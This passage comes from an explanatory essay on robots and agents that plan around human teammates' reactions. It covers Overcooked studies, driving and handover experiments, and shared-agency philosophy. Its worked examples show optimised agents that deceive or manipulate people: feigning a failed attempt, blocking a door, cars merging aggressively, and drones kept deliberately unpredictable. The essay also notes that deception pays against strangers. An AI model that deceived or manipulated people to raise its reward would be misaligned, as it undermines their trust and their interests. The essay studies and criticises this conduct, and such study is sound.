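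Only a study with real people can show that they do better with the agent. Participants should play with several agents in random order without knowing which is which, as they did in Kang and colleagues' study. The researchers should also draw each agent from several training runs, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result, as Zhang and colleagues did with eight runs.

A high team score doesn't show whether the agent or its partner adapted. Yu and colleagues point out that people who want a high score may fit in with the agent. It helps to count events such as spoiled pots, onions passed across the counter, or collisions per delivery. Researchers can also compare how the agent acts in the same state when its partner changes, as Zhang and colleagues did with partners of different skill.

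People's ratings of an agent cover things the score leaves out. After each game, Zhang and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with statements such as "The agent adapted to me when making decisions" and "The agent's behavior was frustrating." Separate questions are useful because an agent may be efficient and still annoying. Yu and colleagues give ratings more weight than the score, arguing that a person with an unusual preference may be content with fewer points. But people can report only their impressions, so someone who has learned to keep out of the agent's way may report that the agent was rarely an obstacle.

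These studies all measure how well new teammates work together. In the 2025 and 2026 studies, people spent from about one to 20 minutes with each agent, usually in a single sitting. Such short sessions suit the aim of zero-shot coordination but provide little evidence about lasting teamwork. An agent that is easy to play with at once may leave little room for improvement, while one with a rigid but efficient routine may be better after a week of practice. To test this, researchers would have to bring the same pairs back over days or weeks and track the person's behaviour as well as the score, because people change as they get used to a robot.

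## Why any policy that gets the right reactions counts as optimal

Designers judge a robot's policy by expected reward, whether they train it with a single clone or a large population of partners. The reward depends on what happens in the task, and it doesn't account for how the robot got its teammate to act unless the designers include that in the reward function. A robot that persuades, misleads or obstructs its teammate can therefore be optimal if the teammate then does what earns the reward.

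### The statement and its proof

Let *τ* be a complete course of events, meaning every state and every action by either party from start to finish. With teammate model *p* and transition function *T*, the robot's policy *π* produces *τ* with probability

*P_π(τ) = P(s_0) × Π_t π(a_t | s_t) × p(h_t | s_t, a_t) × T(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t, h_t)*

where the product runs over the steps of the task. If *R(τ)* is the total discounted reward, the policy's expected reward is

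*J(π) = Σ_τ P_π(τ) × R(τ)*

Many courses of events have the same total reward, so we can group them by that total:

*J(π) = Σ_r r × P_π(R(τ) = r)*

The policy now appears only in the probability of each total. If each total has the same probability under two policies, the policies have the same expected reward, so if one is optimal, the other is too.

The statement holds for any model and any reward function, but it matters for how the robot treats its teammate only if the model includes the human's reactions to the robot and the reward function doesn't penalize how the robot gets those reactions.

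If the model leaves out the human's reactions to the robot, as the habit model of the door game does, it predicts the same human behaviour under every policy, so the robot has no ways of influencing the human to choose between.

Now suppose that the model includes reactions and that the total reward depends only on an outcome *o*, such as which door the table went through and how long that took. Then

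*J(π) = Σ_o R(o) × P_π(o)*

and two policies that make every outcome equally likely will tie, even if the human moved because of an explanation under one policy and because of an obstruction under the other. If the designers subtract something from the reward whenever the robot obstructs the human, the tie disappears. Many real reward functions do include a cost for the robot's time or energy. Such a cost also breaks ties, but it favours whichever means is cheapest, and a trick may take less effort than an explanation.

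The two-step method makes it easy to miss that any policy that gets the right reactions counts as optimal, because it sums over the human's actions to reduce the problem to one decision-maker. In that problem, pushing a box and giving a person a false signal are both actions that change the probability of the next state. Adding the person's beliefs to the state would help the robot predict what a misled person will do later. But a false belief would lower the robot's score only if it led to less reward later or if the reward function penalised it.

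### What counts as influence

*Influence* is robot behaviour that raises the robot's expected reward by changing what the human does. This definition follows *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025). Other researchers have measured influence by the change in behaviour alone, for example by checking whether people act differently when the robot is absent. Sagheb and colleagues add the condition about reward because not every change is meaningful. A robot's noisy motor may change people's behaviour by making them look up from their work, but this is influence only if the robot's reward rises as a result.

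Influence requires interdependence. The robot's performance must depend on what the human does, and the human must be willing to change their actions in response to the robot. The definition of influence covers only the robot's actions. A robot's posture or appearance can also make people more willing to cooperate, but its designers choose those in advance.

Nothing in the definition separates good advice from a trick. Both change what the human does and both can raise the reward.

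### Three ways to bring the human to door B

In the door game, the team earns 10 if both carry the table through B, but the human has a habit of choosing A. Suppose the robot can now act before the pair commit to a door. It can explain that B is wider and nearer the van, pretend to try A and fail so that the human concludes the table won't fit, or stand in front of A. The robot then goes to B, and the team earns nothing if the human still goes to A.

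| What the robot does before going to B | Cost | Probability that the human goes to B | Net expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Explains why B is better | 1 | 0.80 | 7 |
| Feigns a failed attempt at A | 1 | 0.90 | 8 |
| Blocks A | 0.5 | 0.95 | 9 |

The earlier best response, going to A without trying to influence the human, is worth 4.2, and all three kinds of influence are worth more. An optimiser picks blocking. More persuasive explanations would not make explaining the better choice, because even one that always worked would earn 10 − 1 = 9, the same as blocking.

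To make the optimiser explain, the designers would have to penalise blocking by more than 2 and feigning by more than 1. If they penalised only blocking, by 3 for instance, its value would fall to 6 and the robot would switch to feigning, which would still be worth 8.

The penalties also depend on what is at stake. If *V* is the reward for getting through B, *q* a method's probability of success and *c* its cost, then explaining beats another method when the penalty on that method exceeds

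*(q_method − q_explain) × V − (c_method − c_explain)*

With *V* = 10, this gives thresholds of 2 for blocking and 1 for feigning. If the table were worth 100, the thresholds would rise to 15.5 and 10, and a robot with penalties set for the smaller reward would go back to blocking. Rules that forbid some means outright avoid this weakness but have others.

### Handovers

The handovers to a short-sighted person, described earlier, come from *Implicitly Assisting Humans to Choose Good Grasps in Robot to Human Handovers* (Bestick, Bajcsy and Dragan, 2017). According to Dragan, the robot chooses its own actions with the person's reaction in mind:

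*u_R\* = argmax R(x_0, u_R, u_H\*(u_R))*

Here *x_0* is the starting state, *u_H\*(u_R)* is the person's predicted reaction to the robot's actions *u_R*, and *R* is the negative of the person's total physical discomfort in taking the object and putting it down.

Suppose a person can take a mug by the handle or by the rim. Taking the handle causes them 1 unit of discomfort now and 8 at the shelf, where they have to twist their arm. Taking the rim causes 3 now and 2 at the shelf. A short-sighted person takes the handle, for a total of 9. If the robot holds the mug so that its fingers partly cover the handle, taking the handle might cause 4 units of discomfort now. The person then takes the rim, for a total of 5.

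This robot helps by making the person's preferred option less attractive, as does a robot that blocks door A. Unlike that robot, this one maximises the person's own comfort, so a grip that strained their wrist would lower its score. But the reward does not cover everything the person might care about, such as holding the mug by the handle.

The formula for comfort can also vary from person to person. In *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers* (Bestick, Pandya and colleagues), the robot estimates an individual's formula by handing over objects in different positions and observing how the person takes them.

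### Cars among human drivers

The driving model described earlier gives the car and the human separate rewards, so the car has no reason to maximise the comfort of the driver in the next lane. The model comes from *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), which used inverse reinforcement learning to fit the driver's reward to demonstrations in a driving simulator.

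The planner improves the car's manoeuvre by small steps, and for each step it needs to know how the car's reward *R_R* changes with its own actions:

*dR_R / du_R = ∂R_R / ∂u_R + (∂R_R / ∂u_H) × (∂u_H\* / ∂u_R)*

The term before the plus sign is the direct effect of the car's actions. The product after it is the effect those actions have by influencing the human driver. If a car treats drivers as moving obstacles, *∂u_H\* / ∂u_R* is zero, so the product is zero too.

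To find that factor, the planner uses the fact that the driver's best response is at the top of their reward function, where small changes in their own action make no difference. For example, suppose a driver would like to go at 30 metres per second but dislikes travelling faster than a car that has pulled in ahead. Their reward for speed *v* might be

*R_H = −(v − 30)² − 3(v − u)²*

where *u* is the speed of the car ahead. The best speed is (30 + 3*u*) / 4, so the factor is 0.75. If the car in front slows from 30 to 26, the driver slows from 30 to 27.

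Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, describes the study of this planner with real drivers. Ten people with at least two years' driving experience used a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car's reward favoured speed and avoiding collisions. In the other conditions, the researchers added a term for a reaction they wanted from the driver.

| Reaction added to the reward | What the car did | What the drivers did |
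|---|---|---|
| Driving slowly | Merged in front of them | Drove significantly slower |
| Moving left or right | Occupied two lanes | Moved significantly further to the rewarded side |
| Crossing a junction first | Backed up slightly | Went first significantly more often |

All three overall effects were significant (*p* < 0.0001). Real drivers moved in the direction the model predicted, though they did not match it exactly. The researchers had not programmed the car with specific ways to produce these reactions, such as reversing as a signal. It backed up at the junction because, in the model, backing up made it safe for the other driver to go.

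However, the researchers had written the reaction into the car's reward. The experiment shows that a planner can find a manoeuvre that produces a requested reaction, but not that a car with an ordinary goal would come to influence people. It also doesn't show how much the car gained by predicting reactions. Dragan's summary describes the control car as one that treated people as obstacles, but in Sadigh's account the two cars had different rewards.

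The evidence about ordinary goals comes from simulation, where Sadigh and colleagues report that the car also merges in front of a human when this gets it to its destination faster. In a lane change shown on their poster, the car merges ahead of the human, while a car that treats the driver as an obstacle merges behind. Merging ahead saves the car time but disadvantages the other driver, and the car's reward need not account for that.

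This plan depends heavily on the prediction. Sadigh acknowledges that some drivers are more aggressive than the fitted model and would not brake for a merging car. A wrong prediction loses a few points in the door game, but on a motorway it could cause a crash. Drivers may also react differently once they have met such cars often enough. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warned that cars were becoming more aggressive as their planners began to treat interaction as a game. We would expect this from the proof, because if the car's reward covers only its own progress and safety, inconvenience to others has no effect on which manoeuvre it picks.

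### Influence learned from recordings

In the handover and driving studies, the designers wrote a formula for how people react. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) instead used recordings of people playing Overcooked together to train an agent to influence people. Offline reinforcement learning computes a policy from a fixed set of recordings, without using a simulator or experimenting on people during training.

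The recordings contained no examples of successful influence on the new tasks, so the agent had to combine pieces of different games. A player might pick up a plate by mistake and leave it on a counter in one game, and a player in another might notice a nearby plate and use it to serve soup. Suppose people pick up a nearby plate 60% of the time, and soup that the partner delivers is worth 40. Ignoring discounting, a kitchen with a plate near the partner is then worth at least 24. The learning algorithm passes that value back to putting a plate there, even though the recorded player only did it by accident. The algorithm also lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the recordings, so that the agent doesn't act on wild guesses.

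The researchers recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps under the usual rules. In five more, one player secretly earned a small reward for moving ingredients to counters, which produced more varied behaviour. They then changed the task. Soup was worth double in Asymmetric Advantages if the human delivered it, and in Forced Coordination if it was made only from tomatoes. People who played for the usual reward would therefore do badly, and the agent could earn more by changing their behaviour.

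Ten people played with the agents, completing 30 games of 400 steps for each kitchen and method. The offline agent scored higher on average than a clone of all the recorded play, a clone of the ten best games, and a Fictitious Co-Play agent. In one game, it put a plate on the counter next to its partner and went to fetch ingredients. The partner dropped their onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues checked the recordings and found the parts of this manoeuvre but no example of the whole.

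They also tested whether an agent could change a person's strategy for longer than a single action. This agent inferred a latent strategy from its partner's recent behaviour and chose its actions accordingly. It learned from 20 recorded games for each of two kitchens where players could get in each other's way. Tomato soup again earned double the reward. In one game with a human partner, the agent blocked the way to the onions until it inferred that the partner was going for tomatoes, then went back to its own work. It scored noticeably higher than an agent that saw the same history but had not separately learned to summarise the partner's strategy.

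To test whether the agents scored well because they influenced people or because they were better cooks, the researchers paired them with a scripted partner that always picked up onions and could not change. All the agents then scored about the same, which is good evidence that influence accounted for the difference in their scores with people. Pairs with human partners also earned much more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence, because the pots start empty and people need time to get used to the game, so scores would probably rise anyway.

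Blocking and placing plates were the best methods only among those available to the agent. It could move, wait and handle objects, but it could not tell its partner that tomatoes were worth more. In the terms of the door game, explaining was not on the list of options, so the optimum had to be a physical action. A robot can explain only if its designers give it a way to do so.

Hong and colleagues warn that a robot with information its partner lacks can act as a coach, but will lead its partner astray if it has the wrong objective. If the robot influences a person rather than just adapting to them, a mistake in its reward can spoil the person's choices as well as its own.

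### Steering teams

More recent methods reward influence directly during training. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) extended Overcooked to teams of three, where the shared reward was often too rare to teach the agents much. In one kitchen, agents trained in the ordinary way struggled to discover even a simple assembly line.

The researchers therefore gave simulated teammates a bonus for affecting one another. At each step, the program identifies the action that would change the kitchen most, such as moving an object that others need. It then predicts whether a teammate will take that action within the next few steps, both with and without knowledge of what the first agent has just done:

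*bonus = average over teammates of max(q − ω, 0)*

Here *q* is the predicted probability given the first agent's action and *ω* is the probability without that information. If an agent's action raises one teammate's probability from 0.3 to 0.7 and lowers the other's from 0.5 to 0.4, the bonus is (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2.

The formula rewards the rise in probability, however the agent causes it. An agent could raise it by passing its teammate an onion or by leaving the teammate nothing else to do. Sheng and Paleja recognise that this kind of influence may not help the task, so they combine the bonus with the game's reward. They also tried rewarding agents directly for handing things over, and some of these agents passed objects back and forth without making more soup.

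The deployed agent trains with a pool of such teams. For each team *m* in the pool, the researchers compute a quality score *S(m)* between 0 and 1. A neural network estimates the probability *p(m)* that the current play comes from each team, and the quality of the current play is

*Q = Σ_m p(m) × S(m)*

The agent earns a steering bonus whenever *Q* rises over the next few steps. Suppose the pool has two teams with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. If the probability of the better team rises from 0.2 to 0.6, *Q* rises from 0.42 to 0.66 and the bonus is 0.24, before weighting. The agent isn't penalized when *Q* falls, so it could earn the bonus twice if a team slips back and recovers. The game's own reward limits how much the agent can gain this way.

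The method improved team performance over rival methods with simulated partners, with partners based on language models, and in a study where 30 people played in teams of two humans and one agent. With two human teammates, an agent can raise the score by changing how the people work with each other as well as how they work with the agent, and either change counts equally under the objective.

### Influence that reveals a goal

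Robots can also influence people in order to learn about them. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) used the information bonus mentioned earlier to make a car provoke reactions that reveal a driver's style or attention, for instance by inching forward at a junction. This probing gave significantly better estimates than passive observation.

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) shows how a robot can use what it learns. In its simulations, a car first tests how fast the driver behind it wants to go. The car can't learn this just by observing, because a driver stuck behind it appears content with its speed. If the preferred speed is above a chosen cutoff (23 metres per second in one example), the car approaches a gap in the next lane and brakes to block the driver, who then changes lanes. The researchers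 describe this as helping the driver to merge.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, published in September, generalised the approach. Many goals begin with the same actions, so watching a person mix batter doesn't show whether they are making pancakes or muffins. The next action does. The researchers call a state where different goals call for different actions a *critical decision point*, and score each state by

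*M(s) = Σ_(i<j) D(π_i, π_j)*

where *π_i* gives the probabilities of the human's next actions if they are pursuing goal *i*, and *D* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

Suppose a person who has mixed the batter reaches for the pan with probability 0.9 if they want pancakes and 0.1 if they want muffins, and otherwise reaches for the muffin tin. The total-variation distance between these two action distributions, a common choice for *D*, is 0.8. While the person is still fetching flour, the distance is close to zero. If the robot considers the two goals equally likely and sees the person take the pan, its belief in pancakes rises to 0.9. Helping to mix the batter therefore brings the choice between pan and tin sooner and also advances the meal. The planner searches over future actions of both parties and balances learning the person's goal against making progress on the meal.

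The researchers tested the method in a cooking task with up to 30 meals and in a game of hide-and-seek, using simulations and real robots. It identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the other methods tested. In hide-and-seek, a robot that steered the hider towards critical decision points caught them sooner than one that explored at random or chased them when they were in view. The method assumes that the robot has a complete list of possible goals and that the person doesn't switch between them.

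The human's interests barely affect the calculation. The formula for *M(s)* is the same for the cook, who benefits when the robot discovers which meal they want, and the hider, who loses when the robot works out where they are going.

### The case for using people's reactions

Supporters of this approach argue that people react to robots whatever the designers do. A car that doesn't account for this still affects other drivers, but it can't predict how. Besides failing to merge, it may get stuck at a four-way stop, according to Dragan. Sadigh and colleagues call such driving physically safe but defensive and opaque, meaning other drivers can't easily tell what the car will do.

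Optimisation also finds useful behaviour that designers might not think of. The designers did not have to list every grip, plate placement or movement at a junction and decide what it would mean to a person. A robot restricted to a fixed set of approved signals might have missed a harmless manoeuvre that worked better. Sadigh compares the car to human drivers, who nudge towards the next lane to see whether somebody will let them in. Drivers can rarely talk to each other, so movement is often their only signal.

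The benefits may extend beyond a single encounter. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes traffic simulations in which some users of autonomous cars accept slower routes, which eases congestion on the faster ones. The average delay in the best equilibrium with these altruistic users was about a quarter of that in the worst equilibrium when everyone chose selfishly. Because this compares the best case with the worst, it shows the room for improvement rather than what a typical city would gain.

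These are good reasons to predict people's reactions, but they don't settle which reactions a robot should be free to provoke, or how. In the door game, a robot that ignores reactions earns 4.2 points. A robot that considers them earns 7 if it may only explain, and 9 if it may use any means. Explanation alone provides more than half of the improvement, and the designers have to decide whether the remaining 2 points justify blocking the door.

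## How people change as they get used to the robot

Blocking and feigning worked better than explaining because their success rates were fixed. In practice, people learn what a robot does, so an action that gets a useful reaction one day may not get it the next. A trick that depends on the person's ignorance will probably stop working sooner than a true explanation.

On the first day, the robot's feigned failure at door A sends the human to B with probability 0.9 and earns 8 after costs. That evening, the human measures the table and finds that it fits through A. On the second day, the trick works half as often, so it earns 0.45 × 10 − 1 = 3.5, less than the 4.2 the robot would get by following the human's habit and going to A. Suppose that an explanation works equally well on both days, but that a human who has seen through the trick no longer believes what the robot tells them.

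| First day | Second day | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Feign | Feign | 11.5 |
| Feign | Follow the human | 12.2 |
| Explain | Explain | 14 |

If the robot can only feign or explain, it feigns on the first day when it plans one day at a time, and explains when it plans for both days. But planning for both days doesn't deter it from blocking, because blocking works whatever the human believes. Unless the human finds a way round the robot, blocking earns 9 a day, or 18 over the two days.

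### Influence that fades

Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested whether a car keeps its influence over the same drivers over repeated encounters. The car used the best-response planner described earlier and was rewarded for slowing the other driver down without a collision. Each participant met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout, and earned points for making progress and avoiding crashes.

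Forty-five people watched the start of each encounter online and chose whether to yield or pass. They passed the car significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first (*p* < 0.001). The change was clear on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout, where few people had yielded initially.

Another ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and in all three settings they got further along the road in the last encounter than in the first. The paper doesn't give standardised effect sizes, but its test statistics imply average changes of about 0.8 standard deviations of the individual changes on the highway, 1.0 at the intersection and 1.8 at the roundabout. These are large effects, though the estimates are imprecise with only ten people. The drivers had practised without the other car until they reached expert scores, so they probably didn't improve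 just by learning to handle the simulator.

### Building adaptation into the model

A designer can respond by letting the teammate model change over time. The robot handled the human who alternated between doors because its state included the human's last choice. The state can also include what the person has learned so far, so the robot can plan over many encounters.

The bounded-memory adaptation model, an early version of this idea, assumes that people decide based only on recent events. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) summarise how it treats a person's willingness to change in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. Each time the pair act, the person either adopts the robot's policy completely or keeps their own. The probability that they adopt it is their *adaptability*, which the robot has to infer.

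Suppose a human starts out going to A every time, and the pair will make five trips. If the robot heads for B, an adaptable human switches to B with probability 0.8 on each trip and a stubborn one with probability 0.1, and anyone who switches stays with B. The robot considers the two types equally likely. Following the human to A on every trip earns 30, and insisting on B every time earns 30.3. Trying B once, then going back to A for good if the human refuses, earns 35.7. A single refusal lowers the probability that the human is adaptable from 0.5 to 0.18, so another attempt isn't worth the risk of a wasted trip. Researchers call this *mutual adaptation* because the robot leads people who are willing to change and gives way to those who aren't.

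#### Learning one thing at a time

People may also learn something from a robot without adopting its whole policy. Nikolaidis and colleagues studied this with a robot that helps clear a table. The robot doesn't know where one of the bins is, so when it reaches for a bottle, it may knock another bin, which holds the person's cups, off the table. It is also too weak to lift the farther of two bottles unless somebody empties it first. At first, the person doesn't know about either limitation. The table of outcomes shows how many objects end up in the bins.

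| Robot's action | Person only clears the cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the researchers' model of *partial adaptation*, a person who sees the robot try an action has a 0.9 probability of learning the right response to it, and learns nothing about the robot's other actions. The researchers compared this with a model of *complete adaptation*, in which a person who sees one attempt of either kind has the same probability of learning the right response to every action.

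The two models lead to different plans for three rounds. Under complete adaptation, the robot should start with the nearest bottle and then go for both, for a predicted total of 1 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 8.56. Under partial adaptation, the same plan is worth only 1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6, because somebody who has only seen a bin fall has no reason to empty a bottle. The robot does better to try for both bottles in the first round, fail, and collect 3.6 and 3.96 in the remaining rounds.

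Sixty people then each worked with a real robot running one version of the planner. The partial-adaptation robot earned 42% more when it had to infer what people had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked them after each round and entered the answer. Without these questions, six of the ten people whose robot had started with the nearest bottle left the other bottle full in the second round. The model overestimated how quickly people would learn. Only 73% of those who saw the robot fail with both bottles gave the right response in the next round, though everybody had learned by the third.

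This is good evidence that a robot should keep track of what its partner has seen. It doesn't show how the planner compares with a robot that just asks the person to empty the bottle, because the robot's actions did not include speech.

The robot's real failure taught people something true, whereas the faked failure at A in the door game teaches the human something false. The planner does the same calculation in both cases, giving up some reward now to change what the person does later.

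### Strategies that shift between encounters

Nikolaidis and colleagues specified in advance what people could learn. Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022), in *RILI*, have the robot learn this from experience. They assume that a person keeps to one latent strategy during an encounter and then picks the next by a rule that may depend on what the robot did. The rule differs between people and may change over time for the same person.

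A neural network compresses the robot's states, actions and rewards from the last four encounters into ten numbers that represent the partner's next strategy. A second network uses these numbers to predict the reward from a given course of action. The robot trains with several simulated partners and learns a policy for choosing actions that earn good rewards now and lead the partner to good strategies later. With a new partner, the robot retrains the two networks but keeps the policy fixed. It then picks the stored behaviour with the highest predicted reward.

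In the test, a robot arm pushed four coloured blocks different distances across a table, and a person stacked them into a tower. The robot earned more reward when the blocks were stacked in a particular order, which the person didn't know. Eighteen people each built 35 towers with this robot or with one using an earlier method, which assumes that everyone follows the same rule. In the last five rounds, the new robot earned significantly more reward (*p* < 0.001). It had learned to space the blocks so that people took the nearest one first, while the older method often left all four at a similar distance.

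However, the researchers told each participant which building rule to follow, because they expected that everyone would otherwise build from the bottom up. The study therefore shows that the robot can identify and use a person's rule, including one that wasn't in its training. It doesn't show what happens when people notice that the robot is arranging the blocks for a purpose.

*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) came closer to testing that with a game of tag. In the game, 22 people hid on the edge of a circle from a virtual pursuer and could change tactics whenever they liked. The pursuer started with no knowledge of the game and learned over 15,000 rounds, nearly 700 per person. It caught people 37% more often than a pursuer trained by an older method. By the end, it had also led them to hide more often in the half of the circle closer to its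 starting point.

A physical robot could not learn that slowly, so for a second study Parekh and Losey trained a robot arm on 10,000 encounters with simulated people before testing it with 11 participants. The robot had to pick the same block as the person without seeing their choice. Over 30 rounds, it matched people significantly more often than the older method, which made the safe choice of the middle block 87% of the time. But the researchers again asked people to keep to one pattern throughout.

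### Learning how people learn

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, modelled the learning process itself. Their participants steered a robot arm with hand gestures, and the arm had a constant tendency to drift to one side. Write *θ* for a person's current idea of how the arm moves. After each movement, the idea changes according to

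*θ_(t+1) = f(θ_0, everything the person has seen and done so far)*

Nobody can observe *θ*, so the researchers looked for a function *f* that made people's actual commands probable. They assumed that people are noisily rational given their current beliefs, and fitted a neural network to the first attempts of 12 people. The robot then planned with *θ* as part of the state. Its reward was lower the more wrong the person's idea was and the more the robot altered their commands.

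The resulting robot began by exaggerating its own drift, which helps a person learn the real drift sooner. Suppose the arm normally drifts 10 centimetres on each movement. The person starts by expecting no drift, and after each movement adjusts their expectation by a fifth of the error. After three movements they expect a drift of 4.9 centimetres. If the robot exaggerates the drift to 20 centimetres on those three movements, they expect 9.8 centimetres, which is close to the real drift, and the robot can stop exaggerating.

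Ten other people tried the arm with and without this teaching. Their commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones when the robot taught them (*p* = 0.001), but they did not report that the arm was easier to control or that they understood it better. Tian and colleagues suggest that attempts of about a minute were too short for people to notice.

Here the designers included the accuracy of the person's beliefs in the reward. In some of their simulations they left it out, and the robot was only supposed to finish the task with little interference. A simulated person wanted to put an object on a tray, not knowing it was too full. The robot pushed hard towards the empty tray at the start, until the person came to prefer it, because this saved effort later. The reward did not include changing the person's mind, and the robot would have done the same if it had been wrong about the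 trays.

### Keeping people guessing

Sagheb and colleagues had a different remedy for fading influence. If people get round a robot because they can anticipate it, the robot might keep its influence by being harder to anticipate. In their most successful version, the robot's reward becomes

*R_new = R + λ × H(b)*

where *b* is what the person will believe, at the next encounter, about whether the robot cares about avoiding collisions. *H* is the entropy of that belief, a measure of uncertainty, and *λ* sets how much it counts. A person who thinks that either answer is equally likely has an entropy of 1 bit, and one who is 90% sure has an entropy of 0.47. The robot earns most when people have no idea whether it will stop for them. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot may mislead people.

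In one experiment, a drone repeatedly crossed the path of 11 people who were carrying blocks across a room. Each person made 25 crossings with an ordinary drone and 25 with an unpredictable one, which sometimes gave way early and sometimes late. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing off than the ordinary one (*p* < 0.001).

With the ordinary drone, the rise in backing-off time between the first eight crossings and the last eight was not significant (*p* = 0.09), so the study provides little evidence of fading. The researchers also didn't test a drone that always gave way late, so the unpredictable drone may have won the right of way because it was sometimes bolder, rather than because people couldn't read it.

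#### The 2025 framework

The later framework from Sagheb and colleagues, which supplied the definition of influence used earlier, describes the person with two hidden variables:

*z′ = g_short(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)*

*φ′ = g_long(s, a_R, a_H, φ)*

Here *z* is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and *φ* is the set of rules by which they change strategy, such as slowing down whenever the car merges. The robot's action *a_R* and the human's action *a_H* affect both. A driver who has met several merging cars may drop the old rule and start to accelerate instead. Earlier latent-strategy methods correspond to a fixed *φ*. The robot plans over a belief about both variables, so it can account for how a merge today will affect the driver's later reactions.

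Twenty people drove alongside cars with three planners, with 60 trials for each planner and 180 in total. One car used the full framework, one used the best-response planner from 2022, and one used that planner with random noise in its movements. All three slowed people down at first. Over the whole study, the framework's car slowed people significantly more than either of the others, on the highway and at an intersection (*p* < 0.001). Going by the reported statistics, the choice of planner accounted for roughly 14% of the variation in drivers' progress on the highway and 4% at the intersection. The framework's car had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway.

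Participants found this car harder to predict than the other two and felt they had to change their own driving more. This time, the reward contained no bonus for keeping people uncertain. Random noise also did not preserve the car's influence, so variation alone is not enough to preserve it. The 2025 paper reports the 2022 driving and drone studies again, so the evidence for lasting influence comes from 11 people with a drone and 20 in a simulator.

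### Whether a richer model saves the method

A defender of the two-step method could say that fading influence is just an error in the model, and that the best response will account for adaptation once the designers include it. This is partly right. The robot in the two-day example explains instead of feigning once it plans for both days, and people cleared more of the table when the robot's plan accounted for what they had yet to learn.

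But the two-day result depends on the person no longer believing the robot after seeing through the trick. If explanations stay as convincing as before, the robot can feign on the first day and explain on the second, for a total of 15 instead of 14. This plan is better as long as explanations work more than 70% of the time after the trick. If the person also forgets the trick after a day without it, the robot can alternate between the two and average 7.5 a day, compared with 7 for explaining every time. With a model of adaptation, the robot can work out how long to wait before using the trick again. The model also gives it a reason to shape what the person will expect next week, which a robot planning for a single trip doesn't have.

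Designers would also need recordings of the same people over long periods. Suppose feigning worked 90% of the time on the first day and 45% on the second. People may trust the trick half as much each time they see it, in which case it will work 22.5% of the time on the third day. Or half of them may now check the door for themselves, in which case it will keep working 45% of the time. Two days of recordings fit both explanations equally well. In one simulation for the 2025 framework, the driver switched between two modes and the robot's model contained the same two modes, but nobody can give a robot a matching list of modes for real people.

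Parekh and Losey derive a bound on how well their robot will do with new people, based on how it did with earlier ones. The bound assumes that both groups come from the same distribution, which may not be true if people change because robots have become common. The 2025 framework has a similar limitation, since *φ* can change but the function that changes it is fixed. A driver who reads in the news that self-driving cars always stop may change in a way that the robot could not predict from earlier encounters.

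The computation also grows quickly. In the table-clearing model, if the robot can't directly observe what people have learned, the number of states is 3 to the power of the number of robot actions. Ten actions give 59,049 states, and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

Even with unlimited data and computing power, the robot would still give no weight to how it gets a person to react, because the earlier proof also covers a model in which the person remembers everything. Adding memory changes how much reward each kind of influence brings over time. The same kind of calculation produced deliberate failure, exaggerated drift and doubt about whether a drone will stop.

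Deception lowers a robot's later reward only if the robot meets the same person again. Many robots, such as self-driving cars on a motorway or delivery drones in a city, will mostly meet strangers. If the robot meets a different stranger at the door each day, feigning earns a reward of 16 over two days and explaining earns 14, at least until people hear about the deception.

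## Manipulation, openness and the teammate's own interests

Even with a perfect model of each stranger at the door, the robot would pretend, because pretending earns more reward. Critics can object that such a robot isn't really working with the person, that it manipulates them or hides things from them, and that it may leave them less skilled or change what they want. Defenders of the two-step method have a reply to each objection, though some replies are better than others.

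### Acting together

The philosopher John Searle imagined people scattered around a park who all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain, and then dancers who make the same movements there as part of a performance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, only the dancers act together. A reward function that depended only on people's positions would give both groups the same score.

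Two people can even intend the same joint outcome without cooperating. In his 1992 paper "Shared Cooperative Activity", the philosopher Michael Bratman considered two people who each intend that they go to New York together, one of whom plans to force the other into the boot of his car. If he succeeds, they will both get to New York as intended, but they will not have cooperated.

*A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) gives five conditions that together are enough for a shared intention, using the example of two people travelling to Boston. Each person intends that they make the trip. Each intends it to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out forcing the other into the car boot. Each intends their detailed plans to fit together, and is ready to respond to what the other does. Other things being equal, each keeps the intention if, and only if, the other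 does. All of this is largely out in the open, so each can know it about the other.

In his 1992 paper, Bratman also required partners to commit to supporting each other. According to Hoffman's *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (2003), he settled for a weak version, in which each partner will help the other in at least some relevant circumstances.

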